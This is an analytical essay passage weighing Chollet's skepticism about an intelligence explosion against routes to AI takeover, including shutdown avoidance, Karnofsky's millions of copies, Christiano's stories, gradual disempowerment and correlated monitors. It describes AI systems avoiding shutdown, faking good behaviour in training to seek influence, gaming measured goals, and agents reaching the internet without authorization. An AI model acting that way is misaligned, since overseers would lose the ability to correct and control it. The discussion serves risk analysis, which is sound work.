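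A developer who sets the final goal still leaves the choice of route to the system, and Chollet's own pathfinding comparison shows why this could be a problem. Suppose a company tells an agent to keep a factory running. The agent can't do that if somebody shuts it down, so a good pathfinder would tend to avoid routes that lead to shutdown. It would do so without fearing death or wanting power, because nobody told it that shutdown was acceptable. This is an example of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, in which many of the same intermediate steps are useful for very different final goals.

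Some agents would have no reason to avoid shutdown, such as those that plan only a few minutes ahead or whose model of the world leaves out their own off switch. Developers can also make accepting shutdown part of an agent's goal. But then safety depends on getting goals right, which is the engineering task Chollet mentioned in 2019. It does not follow from intelligence being a tool that developers will succeed at this task.

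Chollet's own benchmark has moved away from the idea that a person sets a goal and a machine finds the path. In ARC-AGI-3, players have to work out what counts as winning. Inferring the aim of a game is not the same as having ambitions, but it does mean that the systems Chollet regards as closest to human intelligence are the ones that can act well without being told what to do. If such a system has to infer what people want, it can be mistaken.

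Even if all of these problems were solved, a perfectly obedient AI would still be dangerous in the hands of someone who wanted to seize power. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by the people who control superintelligence separately from takeover by AI. Chollet emphasizes how people use the tool, so he has good reason to worry about takeover by the people who control it.

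### LeCun's and Hanson's reasons

Yann LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Hinton and Bengio, but he does not share their fears about AI. In 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the BBC that AI would not take over the world, and called the idea "a projection of human nature on machines", as Digital Trends reported. He thinks that people want to dominate each other because they evolved as a social species, and that engineers have no reason to build such a drive into AI.

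LeCun proposes designing AI around explicit objectives. His 2022 paper "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" describes a system that predicts the results of its possible actions and picks the ones that best meet its objectives. The designers fix some of these objectives permanently, so the system cannot change them through learning. If the fixed objectives heavily penalize harming people, the system should avoid plans that would do so, however intelligent it becomes.

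That reasoning does not depend on how fast AI improves, so in principle it would hold in a fast takeoff. But LeCun expects engineers to make AI safe the way they made jet engines safe, through years of refinement, which requires time between versions. During an explosion, an AI might be designing its successors faster than anyone could test whether the objectives still worked as intended. His dismissal of takeover would then hold only if the designers had got the objectives right at the start.

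LeCun's argument about objectives also applies to a kind of AI that the leading laboratories are not building. Their systems are based on language models, which he has long criticized as impossible to control reliably. A reader who accepts everything he says about objectives might therefore be more worried about the AI of 2026.

In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that progress consists of many small improvements made in many places. Companies copy, buy and trade these improvements, so no single project should be able to pull far ahead of the rest of the world. An AI that tried to take over would face rivals almost as capable as itself.

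Hanson can accept extremely fast change, although people often class him with those who think AI will change things slowly. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, he estimated that a future economy of software copies of human brains might double every month or so. But he denies that one project would outgrow everyone else.

Suppose the leading laboratory is six months ahead of its closest rival. If AI doubles in quality every year, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as good as the rival's. If quality doubles every month, they are 64 times as good. Faster progress turns an ordinary lead into an overwhelming one, unless the rival also catches up faster. If copying and trading also sped up twelvefold, the lead would shrink to two weeks and the leader's systems would still be only about 1.4 times as good.

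Some evidence from late 2026 supports Hanson. OpenAI roughly matched Anthropic's record on the Epoch index about a week after Anthropic set it. But that comparison covers only released models. METR's estimate for Anthropic drew on unreleased ones, and a laboratory that used its best systems only for its own research could build a lead that rivals could neither see nor copy.

The reasons for dismissing takeover therefore differ in what they can withstand. In this table, "holds" means only that the reason, if it is true at all, would still apply:

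| Reason for expecting no takeover | Slow progress | Fast progress shared by many | Fast progress in one laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an explosion, AI cannot get far ahead | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Intelligence brings little extra power | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| AI has only the goals that people give it | Holds if people correct mistakes in time | Needs the right goals early | Needs the right goals early |
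| Many rivals stay close behind the leader | Holds | Holds | Fails |

Chollet's best-developed argument is the easiest of the four to defeat, since any fast takeoff would refute it. The argument that intelligence is not power would hold in any scenario, but it has the least supporting evidence.

### How much depends on the explosion

Some simple arithmetic shows how far doubts about an explosion can reduce the risk of takeover. The total risk has two parts:

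> total risk = (chance of an explosion × risk if there is one) + (chance of no explosion × risk if there is none)

Let the risk of takeover be 50 percent if there is an explosion. These figures are made up for illustration, and nobody knows the real ones. The total then depends on the chance of an explosion and on how dangerous AI would be without one:

| Chance of an explosion | Total, if the risk without one is 1% | Total, if the risk without one is 10% |
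|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25.5% | 30% |
| 20% | 10.8% | 18% |
| 5% | about 3.5% | 12% |
| 0% | 1% | 10% |

If reading Chollet lowers someone's estimate of the chance of an explosion from 50 percent to 5, the total risk falls substantially in both columns, by 22 percentage points where the risk without an explosion is 1 percent and by 18 where it is 10 percent. In the 1 percent column, most of the remaining 3.5 percent still comes from the small chance of an explosion, so further arguments against one would be worth having. In the 10 percent column, 9.5 of the remaining 12 points come from futures without an explosion, so even proof that an explosion won't happen would lower the total only to 10 percent.

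Even a conclusive argument against an intelligence explosion can lower the estimated risk of AI takeover only to the level that would exist without an explosion. Chollet's essay does not address that remaining risk, so a person who already agrees with him should examine it next.

Chollet's shorter forecast makes the step from no explosion to no takeover more important. Someone could be certain that there will be no explosion and still think that human-level AI would bring a 10 percent risk of takeover. If they give human-level AI a 10 percent chance of arriving in the next twenty years, they would estimate the risk of takeover in that period at 1 percent. If they come to expect human-level AI by 2030, their estimate rises to nearly 10 percent, although their view on explosions has not changed. Chollet has made a similar change to his forecast since 2017. He could reasonably answer that 10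 percent is much too high, but he would need an argument about control to show it.

Numbers also clarify the comparison with LeCun. If an explosion is as likely as not, the total risk is 30 percent. Making an explosion very unlikely lowers the total to 12 percent. If well-designed objectives instead made AI ten times safer, the risk would fall from 50 percent to 5 with an explosion and from 10 percent to 1 without one. The total would then be 3 percent, even with the chance of an explosion still at 50 percent. An argument that AI will be safe therefore lowers the total risk more than an equally convincing argument that it will improve slowly. However, nobody has yet built the AI LeCun describes and shown that its objectives hold.

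Whether the total counts as serious depends on one's values. According to Fortune (2025), Bengio thinks even a 1 percent chance of extinction, or of something like the destruction of democracy, would be unacceptable. By that standard, the chance of an explosion would have to be below 2 percent in this example, even if AI posed no danger without one. Few people could justify so much confidence that there will be no explosion at the end of 2026, when METR has found no obvious bottleneck ahead at Anthropic. Someone with a less demanding standard could still accept 3.5 percent, particularly if the precautions were costly.

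### "Bounded, therefore harmless"

Yudkowsky's most general objection is that Chollet infers safety from the existence of a limit, a mistake Yudkowsky calls "bounded, therefore harmless". It is one of a family of errors he named the harmless supernova fallacy, after an imaginary person who reasons that a supernova must be survivable because it cannot be infinitely hot. In his MIRI reply, he remarks that a fire-resistant jumpsuit would not help against one.

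Yudkowsky applies this to Chollet's argument that a mind needs experience of its environment, and to the claim that bottlenecks and resistance will always stop self-improvement. On the second, he agrees that no mind could expand faster than light or use more atoms than exist, but those limits would still allow almost anything that people fear.

Yudkowsky thinks "precedented, therefore harmless" is a related mistake. Chollet had written that civilization's self-improving loop has run for a long time, and that better brains would not change its character. Yudkowsky compares this to saying that society can handle a supernova because it already regulates thermonuclear weapons, which also release heat by fusing light elements. An economy and a nuclear bomb both contain feedback loops, but the bomb's loop runs far faster than anybody can react.

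The objection is sound against Chollet's general claim that every system meets bottlenecks. The accelerating laboratory could still improve its AI enormously within three years even if no round of improvement ever took less than a month. The objection has less force against his claim that progress is actually linear, because that claim is about where the limit lies. If he is right that AI will keep advancing at a steady, familiar pace, the limit is low. We need evidence to tell whether he is right, and the reply to Chollet contains little of it.

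Knowing the limit on AI's capabilities is little help in judging the risk of takeover unless we also know how large an advantage an AI would need. Yudkowsky thought badly designed AI would be a legitimate concern if it surpassed people as far as people surpass octopuses, and told Chollet he could call that difference something other than intelligence if he liked. Neither estimated the smallest gap that would be dangerous. An AI twice as capable as its opponents might pose no threat if they were alert and well organized, but a serious one if they already depended on it.

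Someone can also share much of Chollet's skepticism and still worry about AI. Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, accepted part of Chollet's argument and objected to treating computers as a new species. He compared this to explaining storms by the moods of the gods. As people came to understand the weather, they stopped treating it as an opponent and began to calculate its odds. But Barak thought engineers could already build technology they understood so poorly that they had to treat it as an adversary. He wrote "I am with the alarmists" about the worry over deploying such technology when it could have terrible results, and he saw a "nontrivial chance" that people would create something that eventually destroyed them.

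Barak disagreed with Chollet about pace because he believed science was speeding up. But he worried because people deploy systems whose behavior they cannot predict, and they can do that however fast science advances. He recommended research into verifying that a system stays within set limits, which would be useful whether Chollet or Yudkowsky is right.

### The warning of September 2026

Chan and colleagues made the most authoritative opposing statement in a paper published on September 28, 2026, through a University of Cambridge program on AI science and policy. They treat the automation of AI research as a main reason to act quickly. According to Stan, they list three risks: society could fail to adapt in time, people could lose control of AI, and checks on power could weaken. They wrote that a loss of control could, at the extreme, lead to humanity's marginalization or extinction.

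Their evidence for urgency is how quickly AI is taking over research. In August 2026, AI did 26 percent of Anthropic's R&D work with only light supervision, up from 1 percent in March. Some extrapolations, which they call tentative, suggest that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. A single developer with expert-level systems could then run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. A five-month jump is a weak basis for a forecast two years ahead, particularly if the easiest work to automate went first. Still, 2028 is only about two years before Chollet's own date for human-level AI.

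Their central claim is that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." Suppose a government needs two years to write safety rules, hire inspectors and start enforcing the rules. The steady laboratory, which releases a new generation of AI every twelve months, would release two generations in that time, and the inspectors could learn from both. The accelerating laboratory, whose intervals keep halving, would release its whole series in the same two years, so the inspectors would start work after the important developments had happened.

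This is why a modest chance of an explosion can justify early action. A government that prepares now will have spent some money and effort sooner than necessary if Chollet is right, but one that waits for proof may have no second chance if he is wrong. The argument works well for light precautions, such as requiring laboratories to report how much of their research AI does, but it is weaker for burdensome ones. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that automated research could bring medical cures forward by years, so a long pause would also lead to deaths that earlier cures could have prevented.

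Some risks on their list don't require an explosion. Society would fail to adapt mostly because change came too fast, so the steady progress Chollet expects would ease that problem. But checks on power could weaken even at a steady pace if one company or government controlled AI systems that did the work of millions of tireless experts, and Chollet expects such systems.

Loss of control can also begin while AI is progressing at an ordinary pace. Chan and colleagues cite an incident connected with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents reached the internet without authorization. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. The incident was very far from a takeover, but it happened without an intelligence explosion.

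## How people could lose control without an explosion

Skeptics about an intelligence explosion often suspect that AI poses no very alarming risks without one. In *Why are we worried about ASI*, a forum post about artificial superintelligence, one of them complained of a bait and switch. When people allowed that progress might be slow, the skeptic said, they brought up other problems that turned out to be ordinary ones society could handle in ordinary ways. The skeptic wanted an argument for catastrophe that didn't rely on an explosion, and doubted that anyone could produce it.

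There are at least three arguments that people could lose control without an intelligence explosion. To test them, we can assume that Chollet is entirely right about pace, so AI reaches human level around 2030 and then improves no faster than it does today, and perhaps more slowly. Any danger would then have to come from something other than faster progress, such as the number of AI systems, the goals people train them on, or institutions no longer needing people.

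### Millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, who had spent much of his career looking for cost-effective ways to help people in poor countries, made the argument from numbers in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He thought superintelligence would be dangerous, but that AI no cleverer than people could defeat them too:

1. Training a human-level system takes far more computing power than running it.
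2. So a developer that has just trained one could use the same computing power to run a vast number of copies.
3. The copies do paid work, and the money buys chips for more copies.
4. If a population of AIs comparable in size to humanity coordinated against people, it could win.

Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10³⁰ operations and that each copy would need 10¹⁴ operations a second. The same amount of computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running 300 million copies for one year. That is over 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

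He was picturing a training run in about 2036. The 10²⁷ operations that Ryan Greenblatt expected training runs to reach soon after mid-2025 are a better guess for a large run today, and they shrink the estimate a thousandfold:

| Operations used in training | Operations per second for each copy | Copies that could work for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ (Karnofsky's figure) | 10¹⁴ | 317 million |
| 10²⁸ | 10¹⁴ | 3.2 million |
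| 10²⁷ | 10¹⁴ | 317,000 |
| 10²⁷ | 10¹⁶ | 3,200 |

The lower rows assume that a training run of roughly today's size is enough for human-level AI, that the laboratory uses all its training chips to run the copies, and that the chips work as efficiently as they did in training. The computation needed to run each copy is the least certain number. As a rule of thumb, a language model performs two operations per token for each parameter it uses. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, a model using a trillion parameters could write 50 tokens a second, more than ten times as fast as anyone talks. But a human-level system might need to think for much longer before it answers, as o3 did on a single puzzle at a cost of $4,560. The last row allows for that.

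The chips also remain after the training run ends. If the run of 10²⁷ operations took 100 days, the same chips could then run about 1.2 million copies of the AI at once, assuming each copy uses 10¹⁴ operations a second. Each copy would work about 8,800 hours a year, compared with an office worker's 2,000, so together they would do the work of roughly five million people.

That would be an enormous company, but nothing like a rival to humanity. Reaching Karnofsky's 300 million from 317,000 takes ten doublings of computing power. If computing power doubled every year from 2030, a laboratory would get there in 2040 with no improvement in the AI itself. Karnofsky's argument therefore requires more chips, but not the speedup forecast in Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, where automated researchers could make a decade of algorithmic progress in less than a year.

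The number of copies may also overstate what they can do. Even Patel says current AIs are worse than people at almost everything, so today's agents are not yet copies in Karnofsky's sense. Smith mentions a follow-up post in which Ramez Naam argued that swarms of agents are less effective than many people believe. A million copies that keep interfering with each other's work might achieve no more than a hundred thousand well-organized people.

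Even so, the fourth step is the weakest, because it assumes that the copies act together against people. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that people keep building such systems "for some weird reason" and left the reason for later posts, so he argued only that the AIs could win if they tried.

The reply about competition applies here. If five rival companies each run 60 million copies of their AI, people might face five groups that watch each other instead of a single group of 300 million. Karnofsky answered that a balance of power does not help if the AIs collectively have different goals from people and are willing to cooperate, since only the totals then matter. That is true, but it assumes the AIs would cooperate, which is the point in dispute. Cooperation is most plausible among copies of a single system, which share every fault of the original and have no differences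 to negotiate. Anyone who expects it between companies has to explain why separately trained systems would end up on the same side.

He also expected warning signs, but doubted they would be enough. He pointed out that in civil wars and revolutions, people start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together. Slow progress would give people more years to see the signs, but it would not slow the final change.

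### Institutions that run on measurable goals

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has described one way AI systems might come to work against people without anybody intending it. He expects a takeoff that he calls slow but that would still be very fast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the world economy now doubles about every 25 years, and Christiano expects it to double within four years before it ever doubles within one. Annual growth would rise from about 3 percent to 19 percent and then to 100 percent. He argued for this view in "Takeoff speeds" (2018), partly on the grounds that before anyone can build a remarkable machine, someone can usually build a slightly worse one.

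The economy might give less warning than that. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains that AI could advance steadily and still have little effect on total output until it is almost powerful enough to transform the economy. In a made-up case, AI starts out producing 0.1 units while everything else produces 100. AI's output triples every year, and the rest stays the same:

| Year | AI's output | Growth of the whole economy |
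|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 1.8% |
| 4 | 8.1 | 5.3% |
| 5 | 24.3 | 15% |
| 6 | 72.9 | 39% |

The AI sector's own growth rate never changes. Chollet would expect bottlenecks to interrupt this growth, perhaps well before the sixth year. But a government that watched only national statistics would see nothing unusual for three years, and would then have two or three more years to respond.

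In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described what might go wrong during such years. His first story runs as follows:

1. Trial and error works for goals that somebody can measure quickly. A campaign can test which message gets Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether Alice would help to create the society Bob wants.
2. AI can try far more strategies than people can, so it gets much better at measurable goals than at the rest.
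3. Companies, police forces and legislatures put such systems in charge of more and more because the figures improve.
4. The figures drift away from what people wanted, and for a while people fix them.
5. The fixes become too complicated for human reasoning, so people hand that job to AI too, with another measurable goal.
6. People can no longer steer their institutions.

Suppose a city trains an AI to reduce reported crime. Reports fall from 10,000 a year to 8,000 because the police patrol better places. Then the system learns to make complaints tedious to file, and reports fall to 5,000. A survey of victims would reveal this, since it would still find about 8,000 crimes, and the city could then train the system on the survey instead. Christiano's story requires some system to learn to distort the survey too, and then each measure that replaces it, until nobody has an independent count.

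That makes the fifth step the weakest, and it is also where slow progress helps people most. If the AI of 2035 is only slightly better than people at finding tricks, a competent auditor with a year to work should catch many of them. Christiano grants that these problems are worse when progress is fast, though he writes that he is "scared even if we have several years". Several years is a short time for a legislature, and he doesn't say he would be equally scared with several decades.

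His reply is that time helps only if people agree that something needs fixing. In his story, people get richer for a while, well-informed observers disagree about whether things are going badly, and a state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. That sounds plausible, since societies have argued for decades about problems that were much easier to measure.

In Christiano's second story, people lose control more abruptly. A system that seeks influence has good reason to perform well in training, because good performance gets it deployed, so it is hard to distinguish during training from a system that is just trying to do its job. If many such systems ran important services, they might cooperate until a war or a serious cyberattack left people unable to recover from a mass failure, and then stop. The weakest step is the assumption that training would produce influence-seeking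 systems, since Christiano said he did not know how often it would.

He added that years of slow progress might teach people less than they hope, because if companies catch every small failure early, there will be no medium-sized failure to convince the public that the risk is real and worth paying to reduce.

Rival AI systems could reduce this danger by monitoring each other. Three monitors that each miss one harmful act in ten would together miss only one in a thousand if they fail independently, but still one in ten if they all miss the same acts. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano worried that people would have to automate the monitoring with machine learning, which would put the monitors under the same pressure to seek influence. Competition therefore protects people to the extent that companies train their systems differently. If every company copies the leader's methods, people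 get much less protection than the number of companies suggests.

### States and economies that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, do without even the influence-seeking systems. In their account every AI could do exactly what its owner asks, so Chollet's view that intelligence is only a tool gives no protection. Their six claims form roughly this chain:

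1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but largely because they cannot function without human work.
3. Competition pushes companies and governments to replace people with AI that does the work better or more cheaply.
4. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them.
5. As one institution drifts, it pulls the others along instead of being corrected by them.
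6. People permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and in the worst case cannot meet their basic needs.

In their second claim, which is the original one, Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy's and the state's dependence on people protects them more than elections do. Workers have received about 60 percent of American GDP for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for each other. States need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues think the value of this dependence is hard to recognize because nobody has seen a modern society without it.

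The nearest thing to a test is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and so doesn't need to listen to its citizens as much. A government that raises 80 percent of its revenue from people's work would lose most of its income in a general strike, so it has to listen to them. If AI companies later supply 90 percent of the revenue, the same strike would cost it a tenth at most.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing the AI companies and paying everyone an income, would shift the burden onto the state. The government would have a great deal of economic power over citizens, who would no longer have any over it. Asking the state to protect culture from AI-made propaganda creates a similar problem, because it gives officials power over what people may say and hear.

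Rentier states show that a government can neglect people it doesn't need, but they don't show that it must. Norway was an established democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it still is. Institutions can evidently outlast the needs that helped create them, at least for half a century. But Norway still needed its police, its civil servants and most of its workers, because oil never replaced them.

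The fifth step is the weakest, because it requires people to lose every check on these institutions at about the same time, without fighting effectively for any of them. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks they describe a society that slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which is not how societies have usually responded to great changes. People also act on what they expect. Just as a rumor that a bank will fail can cause a run that makes it fail, fear of losing work to AI could set off strikes and new laws long before most of the work has gone.

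Timing matters because strikes work best while employers still need the strikers. If Jedlička is right that people will react early, they will have the most leverage then, but the harms will have barely begun and AI will be making many of them richer. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to shape laws and opinion in the meantime. History gives examples of both outcomes. Jedlička's objection makes a smooth slide into powerlessness look less likely, but he expects that the worst disruption may come from social conflict over AI that doesn't exist yet.

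### "Normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor have the most developed account of how institutions might adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they recommend making society more resilient to AI catastrophes. They oppose drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence because they think such measures would make things much worse. They describe a world in which people and organizations stay in control, and controlling AI becomes a growing part of people's work. In slides with the same title on the World Bank's website, Narayanan expects the effects to unfold over decades and says of catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we're on track."

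This reply applies to the third step of Kulveit and colleagues' chain, in which AI replaces people. If companies take decades to reorganize around AI, workers can retrain and legislators can learn from early mistakes. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control AI safely without also giving it the right goals. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that the effects may be gradual only at first, so a gradual start does not show that AI resembles past technologies.

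*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* describes an interview in which Narayanan apparently foresaw chief executives leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI. Suppose an executive receives a hundred recommendations a month, accepts 99 and rejects one that looks odd. The executive still has the authority to reject any of them, but control of the company depends on being able to spot a bad recommendation among the 99. That gets harder with each year the executive spends approving decisions rather than making them.

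By September 2026 Narayanan had a more exact account of what keeps people in control. He expects companies to give AI any task that somebody can specify, leaving people with the work in between, which is essential but hard to define. He therefore expects people to remain a bottleneck, which he considers a good thing. They don't need to supervise every task, but the overall process needs enough points where someone can see what is going on and intervene. His precedent is software, where AI now writes nearly all of the code at many companies, but those companies still need engineers.

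Narayanan thinks this arrangement could break down if AI started building its successors without people. He argues that governments should regulate that closed loop rather than limit computing power. He also welcomed OpenAI's statement that it should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can do so safely.

This brings Narayanan closer to Kulveit and colleagues than the word "normal" suggests. Both think people are safe as long as important processes require human involvement. They disagree about whether competition will push people out of those processes. A company that removes its last human checkpoint may save money this year but suffer a disaster in five years. Before that disaster happens, competition may force its rivals to remove their checkpoints too. The software industry has so far kept its engineers because it needs them, so its experience doesn't yet show whether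 companies would keep people only to maintain control.

### Whether the same bottlenecks slow correction

All of these replies rely on people having time. Chollet's case against an explosion says that waiting for results, human approval and resistance from others will slow AI down. Correcting AI is also a process in the real world, so the same bottlenecks may slow that as well:

| What holds AI back | Effect on people's ability to correct it |
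|---|---|
| Too few chips for experiments | Little effect on audits and laws, but slower safety research |
| Waiting for results from the world | Slower, because harm also takes time to show |
| People have to approve each step | Easier, because each approval is a chance to refuse |
| Resistance from rivals and the public | Easier, because resistance is a form of correction |

Whether slow progress keeps people in control depends on which bottleneck matters most. Imagine two laboratories that each release one generation of AI a year. In the first, people spend most of the year examining the new system, and they sometimes send it back. In the second, nobody examines it, and the next release takes a year because the laboratory is short of chips. Their progress looks the same on a chart, but only the first is slow for a reason that keeps people in control. The second would speed up as soon as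 it could buy more chips.

An AI system can also spread quickly while improving slowly. Suppose a lending system treats some borrowers unfairly. The harm takes a year to show in the data, investigators need another year to prove the cause, and a law takes three more. In those five years, the system could spread from ten banks to a thousand without improving at all. By then, lawmakers would be dealing with an industry that depends on it. Chollet can answer that adoption is slow too, since companies have to sign contracts, retrain staff and change their procedures. Large organizations are often slow to adopt new systems, but much less so when the system comes as an update to software they already use.

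Chollet's claim that success provokes resistance is a better argument against takeover than any he has drawn from the limits of intelligence. He made it as an argument about pace, but such resistance amounts to the corrective feedback that Jedlička finds missing from gradual disempowerment. If Chollet is right that rivals and the public push back against any growing power, they should push back against AI-run institutions too, provided they still have some means of doing so.

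### Smith's question

Smith asked a general version of this question in the title of his November 20, 2026 essay. He had read a lot of Vernor Vinge's fiction, in which AI usually becomes godlike almost instantly after crossing some threshold. He had become increasingly skeptical that discussions of AI safety should center on whether such an event is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent it.

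He cited Naam and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas as evidence against an explosion. Garicano and Imas found that AI progress has accelerated but that each further step requires more research spending, and they concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. As evidence for an explosion, he cited METR's findings at Anthropic and Patel's claim that today's AIs already work at about ten times human speed. Intelligent people can disagree about this evidence and may still disagree in 2030, so anyone who wants to settle the matter before thinking about control could wait too long.

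In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) points out that the usual claims about superintelligence combine a view of where AI is heading with a view of how fast and how far it will go. The arguments of Karnofsky, Christiano, and Kulveit and colleagues depend mainly on where AI is heading: AI systems become numerous, institutions adopt them, and people do less of the work that matters. None of these changes requires AI research to accelerate.

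But an explosion still matters to safety, because it would take away people's time to audit, strike, legislate or change their minds. If slow AI is fairly safe, the total risk depends heavily on how likely an explosion is, as the made-up risk figures earlier showed. The choice of precautions depends less on that likelihood. Independent audits, differently trained monitors and services that can run without AI would help at any speed. Narayanan's proposal to regulate closed-loop research would also help in both cases, because it would prevent the fastest kind of progress and keep people involved if progress is slow. A general pause in AI development is harder to justify to someone who expects progress to continue at a steady pace.

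### A million workers who never become cleverer

By the estimate above, the chips from one large training run could run about a million AI workers, each as capable as a good professional at anything a person can do on a computer. In this scenario, the workers share what they learn, so when one discovers something, the rest know it by the next day. They accumulate knowledge but never become cleverer than they were on their first day.

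Suppose first that one company runs all the AIs in its own datacenters. Working around the clock, they do as much as four or five million people. They have no special insight into weapons or human weakness, and a capable team of people could understand anything they plan. If they caused trouble, the company could switch them off, and the rest of the world would lose a productive supplier. They could try to escape or find human allies before that, but they would start from a weak position.

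The same million AI workers could be spread across banks, ministries, courts, power grids and the teams that monitor other AI systems. Over ten years, the people who used to do those jobs might retire without anyone training replacements. The AI workers would be no cleverer or more numerous than before, but they would know every procedure in every office. Switching them off would then stop payments and perhaps the electricity supply. A shared fault would appear everywhere at once. Engineers could also correct it everywhere at once, provided that somebody noticed it and still had the authority to order the change.

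Everything Chollet says about the intelligence explosion could be true of these workers. They never improve their own intelligence, and their abilities come from a culture and from each other. Yet the second arrangement is far more dangerous than the first, and the difference doesn't depend on how clever they are or how fast AI progresses. His view therefore doesn't rule out a takeover. To dismiss that risk, people who share his view would need to argue, on grounds of politics and management, that institutions will keep the ability to refuse or replace their AI workers.

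People who fear an explosion also have to concede that the danger looks smaller without one. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) present MIRI's case that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would probably end in human extinction. They say the underlying reason for the danger is that AI progress doesn't stop at the human level. In this scenario it does stop, so most of their case no longer applies. The workers in the datacenter look manageable, and even with the scattered ones, people still have ordinary remedies, such as keeping trained staff in reserve and buying from several suppliers. MIRI's researchers can fairly reply that nobody has shown that real AI would stop at the human level.

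People on either side of the intelligence explosion debate could still ask how long a bank or a ministry would keep working without its AI workers. A regulator could test this by having each institution switch them off for a day.
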